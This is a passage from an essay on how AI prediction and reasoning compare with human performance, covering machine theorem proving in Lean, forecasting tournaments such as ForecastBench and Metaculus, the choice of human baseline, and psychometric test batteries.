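Suppose the market sells shares in "this digit is a 7" for a long series of digits of pi, each too far along for any trader to compute in time, and charges 30 cents a share. A trader who sells one share per digit collects 30 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten. The average profit is 20 cents a share, or about $200 after a thousand digits, and the total keeps growing. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. Only at a price of about 10 cents can neither trader profit in the long run. If the digits had a pattern that a fast program could detect,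 some trader would use that program, and the prices would have to follow the pattern.

The same reasoning keeps prices consistent with one another. If a share in a sentence costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that this holds even for sentences that no proof will ever settle. The theory values a trader's shares in every combination of truth values that basic logic still allows, and one of the two shares pays out in each.

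Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer program can run such a market. The program pools the possible trading strategies into a single firm and each day sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. They call the result "ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. But they did show that one can predict mathematical facts well or badly without being all-knowing, which answers the objection that mathematics leaves nothing to predict. They also concede that the program doesn't decide what to think about next, which a mathematician has to do constantly.

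### Plausible reasoning

George Pólya, a mathematician who studied how his colleagues found their results, described several ways of arriving at a good guess in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). He distinguished demonstrative reasoning, which proves a result conclusively, from plausible reasoning, which only makes a conjecture more or less credible.

One of his main examples is Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on for ever. Euler knew that sin x/x can be written as the infinite series 1 − x²/6 + …, and that it equals zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. An ordinary polynomial that starts with 1 can be split into factors, one for each of its zeros. Euler treated the infinite series as if it were a polynomial and wrote

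sin x/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an x² coefficient of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). Since this must equal −1/6, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.644934. Euler had no proof that the rule for polynomials applied to an infinite series. But he had already calculated the sum to several decimal places by another method, and the two values agreed.

Pólya explained why such agreement counts. If a conjecture A implies a consequence B, and B turns out to be true, Bayes' rule gives

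P(A | B) = P(A)/P(B).

The less likely B seemed beforehand, the more it supports A. Suppose Euler gave his formula a probability of 0.3 and checked only one decimal place, which a false formula would match by luck one time in ten. Then P(B) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and a match should raise his confidence to 0.81. A match to six decimal places would leave him almost certain.

Plausible reasoning can also mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says people had long assumed it was true. If the disproof holds, one can apply the log score to a mathematician's beliefs about conjectures, as with a weather forecast. Someone who gave both this hypothesis and Riemann's a probability of 0.95 would score −0.05 for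 Riemann's and −3.00 for this one. A more cautious colleague who gave both 0.8 would score −0.22 and −1.61, which is better overall. But two conjectures are far too few to judge anyone by, and people rarely attach numbers to the thousands of small guesses they make in a year.

### Guessing and checking

Proving a theorem involves guessing what is true, guessing which step will help and checking that the steps are valid. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains what a proof is using the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is always even, and this simple example involves all three. Someone might guess the theorem after adding 4 to 6 and 8 to 10 and getting an even number each time. More examples could never prove it, but she expects that writing the numbers as 2a and 2b will help. It does, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and she then only has to check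 the algebra.

Her belief that the pattern always holds is a prediction, and so is her expectation that writing 2a and 2b will help. Acting on that expectation is steering. But once she has confirmed that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), she isn't predicting anything, because the check itself establishes the result.

Guessing the next step well makes long proofs much easier to find. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible options at each. A blind search may have to try 10²⁰ sequences. Someone who can always narrow the options to two, including the right one, has at most 2²⁰ to try, or about a million. A program could find proofs without prediction by listing every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a proof. It would eventually prove every theorem, but most interesting ones would take far longer than the sun will last.

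*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that separates guessing from checking. It works inside Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The researchers translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. Its design comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is. AlphaProof's network suggests next steps in an unfinished proof and estimates how far the proof is from completion. The program spends more of its search on the unfinished proofs with the best estimates, while Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

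The network's estimate of how many steps remain in an unfinished proof is clearly a prediction. If it estimates two more steps and the proof needs forty, the estimate was wrong. Lean checks each step without making such an estimate.

A reliable checker also makes it possible to succeed with rather poor predictions. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments on the way to one that passes. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that OpenAI used about ten thousand cooperating agents for its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. To measure how good a machine's guesses were, a tester would therefore have to count its failed attempts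 as well as the theorems it proved.

### What a check establishes

People who check a long proof often end up predicting whether it is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% sure. Their 99% was a forecast of what a complete check would find. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took until 2014. Mathematicians also make such forecasts much faster. When the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah claimed a five-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2018, Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* reported doubts the day after his lecture.

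The November 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was checked differently. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had just published four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour within a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that an independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

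Software can settle the middle two questions and most of the last, but it can't decide whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement before any proof existed, so the statement wasn't written to fit one. A formal check can also mislead readers if the Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but the argument it checks is different from the one in the paper.

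The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct, and that nobody can reasonably claim to understand it. The complaint about certainty is weak. The Kepler referees weren't fully certain either, and several independent programs are less likely to share a mistake than twelve tired referees. The complaint about understanding is much stronger. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

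Understanding is partly predictive too. Someone who understands a proof can often tell which of its ideas will work elsewhere. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. kolaking, in *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*, describes how human researchers read the proof and within a week adapted its central technique to settle another major problem, the sum-product conjecture. Lean's checker can verify a proof but can't tell which of its ideas will work elsewhere. Mathematics therefore supports premise 1 better than catching does. Prediction guides nearly all of the search for a proof, but proving a theorem also requires work that isn't prediction.

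### Where machines stand in late 2026

Machines have improved quickly at mathematics. In 2023, according to e15, ChatGPT scored barely a fifth of the marks in a mathematical olympiad for secondary-school students. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. By late 2026, according to e15, models were getting full marks in international competitions.

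Olympiad problems have known solutions and are meant for talented teenagers. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, reaches research level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when Tier 4 was released in July 2025, and a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large for the corrections to explain. FrontierMath grades only final answers, not proofs, so a model with a high score can find out what is true but may not be able to prove it.

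Research results also test this. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, by its own count. (Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* counts 719, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.) Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, so the collection can't count as 722 established theorems. The release still shook specialists. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems in it that he had worked on for years, e15 reports.

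Later that month OpenAI claimed three larger results. It released its model's output for two of them, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space a needle needs to turn round in, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It initially withheld the third, a proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. The committee members don't claim to understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI hadn't published. The other half of the official problem, the mass gap, remains open.

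The Riemann proof is the most impressive of these results and the clearest example of people and machines dividing the guesswork. By Alpöge's account, he started from a "toy setting", a simpler problem in which two ideas worked together, and looked for a parallel in the real problem. This closely resembles the reasoning by analogy that Pólya described in Euler. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the approach to a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, whose length had to be chosen. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a note in which Alpöge says Claude suggested a length of √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand transformations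 when X is a million.

That was a very good guess about which step would help. The only account of who contributed what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, though he has little obvious reason to understate his own part in solving the most famous problem in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided by early December whether to pay. The institute's president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

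A machine can also guess what is true before there is a proof. In a project on Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that any large enough structure must contain, researchers ran extensive computer searches. An AI system then conjectured a general pattern, proved that it holds, and helped translate the proof into a form that a computer could check.

Mathematicians were much better at predicting that the Riemann hypothesis was true than at predicting when someone would prove it. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan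 Keating told Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that he had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime. These forecasts depended on how fast machines would improve, and decades of work in number theory gave little evidence about that.

### An ability that few people have

One person could easily be both the fielder and the office worker, but very few people are also research mathematicians. Most adults can't follow the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, let alone judge whether it is plausible, and they would probably score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4. A machine could match a typical adult on every task without being able to prove anything new. Research mathematics is part of the human standard only if that standard includes what experts can do, rather than just what a typical person can do.

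Even experts know only a small part of mathematics. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* says that mathematicians often struggle to understand the summaries of papers outside their own area, and that someone who knows both analysis and geometry well counts as a kind of universal scholar. Some areas have fewer than a dozen researchers. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, wanted one of his proofs checked. Nobody else knew the area well enough, so he turned to people who write proofs in a form computers can check.

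Mathematicians may collectively know some things that no individual knows. In 2019 Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* quoted Buzzard as saying he believed that no human, alive or dead, knew all the details of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians accepted the proof because senior experts vouched for it, and each of those experts relied on others for parts of it. Buzzard later planned a five-year project to write the whole proof in Lean. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said that AI did it in 11 days.

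If research mathematics is one of the many domains in which people are supposed to predict well, premise 2 is true of humanity as a whole but of almost no individual. Comparing one person with OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts raises the same difficulty, because no single mathematician works on so many problems in so many areas. The fairest human counterpart would be a large part of the profession, with its libraries, referees and several decades to work.

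## How far people differ, and which people set the standard

Proving theorems is an easy test if a machine only has to beat a typical adult, and an extremely hard one if it has to outdo the whole mathematical profession. Whether a machine matches people therefore depends on which people set the standard. There are at least five candidates:

- the median adult, who does better than half of all adults at a task and worse than the other half;
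- the educated adult, the standard that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose in 2025 for a battery based on theories of human cognitive abilities;
- the best expert in each recognised field;
- the union of all human abilities, i.e. everything that at least one person can do;
- an organised group with tools, such as a hospital or a team of forecasters with internet access.

Some invented scores out of 100 show how much the choice matters:

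| Task | Median adult | Educated adult | Best person | Organised group | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a colleague will do | 70 | 72 | 85 | 88 | 86 |
| Forecasting elections | 40 | 60 | 80 | 92 | 84 |
| Proving theorems | 2 | 10 | 90 | 97 | 93 |
| Knowing when one particular ford is safe to cross | 0 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 15 |

If the machine has to match the standard on every task, it passes against the median adult and the educated adult. It also passes against the best experts if only the first three tasks count as recognised fields. It fails against the union of human abilities because a few villagers do far better on the ford task, and it loses to the organised group on every task.

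These columns need not describe real people. The best score in each row probably belongs to a different person, and the median adult is also a composite. Most adults have some speciality, but fewer than half can speak Finnish, fly a plane or set a broken bone, so the median score for each of these is close to zero. A machine that only matched the median adult on every task would therefore have no speciality.

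### How wide the human range is

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, tried to measure how far people differ in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He collected figures for traits and abilities such as height, reaction time and memory span, and calculated the ratio of the highest to the lowest. To limit the effect of freak results, he left out the most extreme person in every thousand at each end. Few of the ratios exceeded 3 to 1, and many were nearer 2 to 1 or lower. For example, if the worst remaining person could repeat four digits after hearing them once and the best could repeat ten, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1.

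Such ratios only make sense on a scale with a true zero, which many measures of skill lack. A chess player rated 2,800 has twice the rating of one rated 1,400, a modest ratio like Wechsler's. But under the usual formula the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(1,400/400)), or about three points in 10,000 games. Adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would cut the ratio to about 1.6 without changing either player's expected score.

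Wechsler also studied things that nearly everyone has or can do. *AI Is Evolving*, by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, describes the opposite case, a test called Humanity's Last Exam, written by nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields. One question asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a certain bone in a hummingbird supports. *AI Is Evolving* suggests that the median person would probably score close to zero, in which case a ratio of best to worst has no meaning. Leading models at the time scored between 3.3% and 18.8%, so they had probably already passed the median adult, though a classicist could have beaten them on the tombstone question and an ornithologist on the hummingbird question.

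Another way to gauge the range of human ability is to measure how long machines took to cross it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to matching or passing the best people at several tasks. Its estimates are about 49 years for chess, at least 30 for Go and about 21 for the computer game StarCraft. For classifying photographs, it estimated that programs took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

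These times also depend on how much effort and computing power researchers were using, so they aren't a direct measure of how far people differ. The end points can also be unreliable. The best-known human results for the photographs came from just two people, who mislabelled about 5% and 12% of them. Still, the half-century in chess is good evidence that a machine can reach an ordinary human level at a task and remain well below the best people for decades.

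### Levels set by percentiles

Morris and colleagues define their levels of AGI with percentiles rather than ratios. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general at any level, a system has to reach that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

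Restricting the comparison to skilled adults can greatly lower a system's rating. To judge a system's written English, for instance, Morris and colleagues would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose ten of a town's 1,000 adults play the cello, and a machine plays about as well as the middle of the ten. It is at the 50th percentile among cellists, which makes it Competent, but it is better than about 995 of the 1,000 adults, which would make it a Virtuoso if everyone were counted. The two rankings would be almost the same for an ability that nearly everyone has, such as working out that a colleague has the wrong day.

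Using skilled adults as the standard avoids the problem that the median adult scores close to zero on specialised tasks, but somebody has to decide who counts as skilled. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika doubt that we can sort people meaningfully into the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles outside well-defined skills in competitive markets. Chess players have rankings, but it is hard to say who belongs in the 90th percentile at comforting a friend, or even which people to rank.

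Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that the levels look more neutral than they are. Morris and colleagues wanted to provide a common language for comparing systems, but they leave out physical tasks, which are no harder to score, without explaining why. Under their scheme, a machine could be rated a general Virtuoso even if it failed at every physical task. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think any definition of AGI has to make choices of this kind, and they ask only that its defenders admit making them.

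### Scoring forecasts of real events

In forecasting tournaments, people and machines state probabilities for public events, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If r is the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(r − o)².

A lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 0.5 always scores 0.25. The Brier score never exceeds 1, unlike the log score, which rises without limit as a wrong forecast becomes more confident.

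If a forecaster gives an event a probability of r and its true chance is p, the average score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when r equals p, while the second depends on the question. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on a question where the chance is 50%, but about 0.01 on one where it is 99%. Scores from different sets of questions therefore can't be compared directly, because one set may be easier.

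The best evidence on how far people differ in predictive ability comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead. It was one of five research teams in a tournament that a United States intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast hundreds of political and economic questions. It randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone or in teams, and with or without a short training course in probability. After each year it named roughly the top 2% superforecasters and put them in elite teams.

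The superforecasters kept their lead as a group the following year, when most of them should have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports, from a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Part of this advantage may have come from working in elite teams, since the project selected its best forecasters and improved their conditions at the same time.

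Superforecasters don't fit neatly into any of the five candidates. They are among the best at forecasting, but they usually aren't experts on the subjects they forecast, and they often work in groups and use tools.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with expert forecasters. Some of its questions come from databases, such as a series of share prices. Others come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. When the benchmark first appeared, the expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the forecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress for the models, and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026.

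AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above them on market questions. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones the new systems answered. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but warns that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had raised the same objection when superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result,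 but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

People also disagree about whether the standard should be one person or many. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd. Taking the median can give the crowd an advantage. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.12, while the squared error of their median forecast, 0.7, is 0.09. The person who did best this time may do worst on the next question, so over many questions the median can beat nearly every member of the crowd. Some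 AI entries are now crowds themselves. Cassi's system, for example, combines several models.

### When the human side changes

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with its whole community of users and with a small group of "Pro Forecasters" whom it selects. In February 2026, it projected that AI could pass the community by April 2026 but the Pros only by the middle of 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). Both projections used the same kind of questions and the same trend in AI performance, so the gap of more than a year was entirely due to the choice of comparison group.

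On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The hundreds of entrants had forecast the price of Brent crude, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and other events. They earned more points the longer their forecasts stayed close to the truth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat start-ups that had raised millions.

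The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and its questions run for only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of those start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Winning one still means beating hundreds of people who forecast by choice and are probably much better at it than the median adult.

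Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, called FutureEval, in which ten Pros and a large number of bots answer the same questions. The organisers hide the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. They combine the ten Pros into one team and the ten bots that did best on other questions into another. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

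Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that the bot team scored −0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the spring of 2026, so nearly all the improvement came in less than a year.

The individual results favour people more. In the summer tournament, four of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the spring, Metaculus found that nine of the ten did, even though the teams were already nearly level. Metaculus trusts the team result more, because luck can easily move individuals up or down a long ranking. But the individual ranking is the better test of whether any machine can match the best human forecaster, and no bot had yet done so in this group and on these questions.

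In the second half of 2026, machines beat the people who entered an open contest, roughly equalled a team of selected professionals, and lost to the team's best few members individually. All three results are for questions about whether something will happen. Conditional questions instead ask how one event would change the chances of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute guess that AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. These questions matter most for choosing a policy, because that requires knowing what each option would lead to.

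### Whether a machine has to do everything

In a *Nature* comment, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, conclude that today's models have human-level intelligence. Their conclusion relies on the argument that it would be unfair to require a machine to do every cognitive task, because no individual person can, and we still consider individuals generally intelligent. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they also think general intelligence doesn't require perfect knowledge, a human-like design or abilities beyond those of people.

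They then look for evidence at three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test requires. The second is expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, along with competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judge that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this.

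This is a good argument against using the union of human abilities as the test. Nobody could pass it, so a machine's failure can't show that it lacks an intelligence that ordinary people have. The argument is less convincing when used to excuse particular gaps. The *Nature* comment says that physical skill isn't necessary, because Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence. David Duffy, a reader of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, makes a similar point about memory. He compares a model that can't recall earlier conversations to a person with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who may still be generally intelligent.

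It is fair to excuse a machine for lacking an ability that some intelligent person also lacks, but many such excuses together can excuse too much. Hawking couldn't walk but could remember what he had said the day before, while a person with Korsakoff's syndrome may forget yesterday's conversation but can probably catch a ball. If we excuse a machine from everything that some intelligent person can't do, it needs only the abilities that all intelligent people share, and a machine with only those might be less capable than any of them. A fairer rule would allow the machine about as many gaps as one person has, but applying it would require a way to count gaps.

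Daniel Story, another Daily Nous reader, notices that the comment changes its standard. It starts from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later treats a demand for bodily skill as a bias in favour of humans. Story points out that the definition was already about humans. It is also hard to exclude bodily skill on the grounds that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, because a fielder has to judge the flight of a ball to know where to run.

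Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that models do well on many tests but deny that this amounts to general intelligence. They think the term has always meant flexible competence in new situations, and that models that do well on tests often do worse when the situation changes slightly. Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that models had solved only isolated and sometimes obscure problems in mathematics, but by August 2026 models could solve important open ones, according to *Telling the Future*. Their point about reliability is harder to dismiss. A person's gaps are usually predictable, since someone who can't read Palmyrene script generally knows it, while a model may answer one version of a question correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same.

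Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the comparison itself. He argues that our concept of intelligence comes from people, whereas a language model's training already explains what it does. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. This requirement seems too strict, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism, and the same is presumably true of a brain.

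The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question because it sees human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This fits the forecasting results well. Once we specify which people and tasks we mean, and whether the people work alone, fairly little disagreement remains about whether machines match human forecasters.

### Achievements that no individual could manage

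Agüera y Arcas, who equates intelligence with prediction, thinks comparisons with individuals overrate what one person can do. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he says that people are not very smart on their own, and that transplanting organs and going to the moon are achievements of collective intelligence. Such achievements depend on specialisation and on theory of mind, because people have to model each other to work together.

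Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue that we have quietly shifted from comparing AI with individual people to comparing it with all people collectively. A model may do worse than a lawyer at law and worse than a chemist at chemistry, but neither expert could do the other's job. They conclude that individual people are now less general than AI models. This is plausible for work that can be done in text, but much less so if the tasks include cooking dinner, calming a child and catching a ball, all of which the lawyer and the chemist can probably do.

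The collective view adds to the problem that mathematics raised for premise 2, the claim that people predict well across an unusually large number of domains. Some of the best-known evidence for that claim, such as submarines that dive deeper than sperm whales, involves things no individual could have built, so it shows what organised groups can do over several generations. A single machine measured against that record has to match thousands of people and their libraries. Comparing the machine with one person instead would require evidence of what one person can do, which is much less impressive.

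AI systems can also work in groups, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes equations, and the best forecasting bots often combine models from several companies. But larger groups don't always do better. In the summer FutureEval tournament, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The Good Judgment Project's elite teams also depended on selection, so a fair comparison between groups would require both sides to choose their members equally carefully.

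A comparison between human and AI forecasters would also have to set limits on time and money. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If both sides had ten minutes and ten dollars, the AI would almost certainly win.

AI is now one of the tools a group can use, which raises a further difficulty. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI as another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. A group that can consult the AI being tested can always copy its answer, so the AI could never clearly beat a group that used it well. To keep the fifth candidate useful, testers would have to exclude AI from the group's tools or allow only tools available by a particular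 date.

### Who is missing from a baseline

Once testers have decided what kind of person to test, they still have to find some, and the people who are easy to find are often unusual. Joseph Henrich and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that about 96% of the participants in a sample of psychological studies came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. Forecasting tournaments have a similar bias in their questions. FutureEval asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell its shares to the public. Questions like these don't test a herder's ability to tell from the sky and the grass when the rains will come.

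Schooling affects how people respond to a test, as well as what they know. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Uzbekistan that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Many farmers who had never been to school said they hadn't been there and couldn't say, while people with some schooling usually answered that the bears were white. A tester would mark the unschooled farmers' answer wrong, but it is sensible not to vouch for something one hasn't seen, and we can learn very little from that answer about how well a farmer predicts a harvest.

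Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise older complaints about human intelligence tests. Teachers' expectations can affect some groups' scores more than others', and so can stereotype threat, the pressure people feel when they risk confirming a bad stereotype about their group. Disability advocates add that standard tests ignore what disabled people can do in their usual surroundings, with their usual help and equipment.

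This last complaint conflicts with the rule that people and machines should work under the same conditions. If a forecasting test presents its evidence as charts, a blind forecaster will do badly unless she gets it in another form. Giving her a written version changes the conditions, but without it the test would measure her eyesight rather than her forecasting. It seems better to apply the rule according to its purpose and give everyone the same evidence in a form they can use. Language models already receive questions in a form they can use, as tokens rather than ink on paper.

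Testing disabled people without suitable materials lowers the human scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, which makes it easier for a machine to pass. Leaving disabled people out of the sample avoids this problem but makes the human range look narrower than it is.

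## Human test batteries applied to machines

Testers who want to compare people and machines across many abilities can build on the work of psychologists, who have given people batteries of mental tests for more than a century and used the scores to work out which abilities go together. Two recent proposals for measuring AGI draw on this work. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published one in October 2025, and Google DeepMind published the other in March 2026. Both offer a reasoned answer to how many kinds of ability a test of breadth should cover, provided that the tests measure the same abilities in machines as in people.

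### How test scores yield g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or "general intelligence", influences all the scores. Psychologists look for such quantities using factor analysis, which estimates how few underlying factors would account for the correlations between tests.

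Suppose a large group of people takes two vocabulary tests and two tests of mental rotation, i.e. turning shapes round in one's head. The vocabulary tests correlate with each other at 0.6, and so do the rotation tests, but a vocabulary test and a rotation test correlate at only 0.3. If each score has a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. Principal component analysis, a simple relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. Here it weights all four tests equally, and its variance is

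1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.2,

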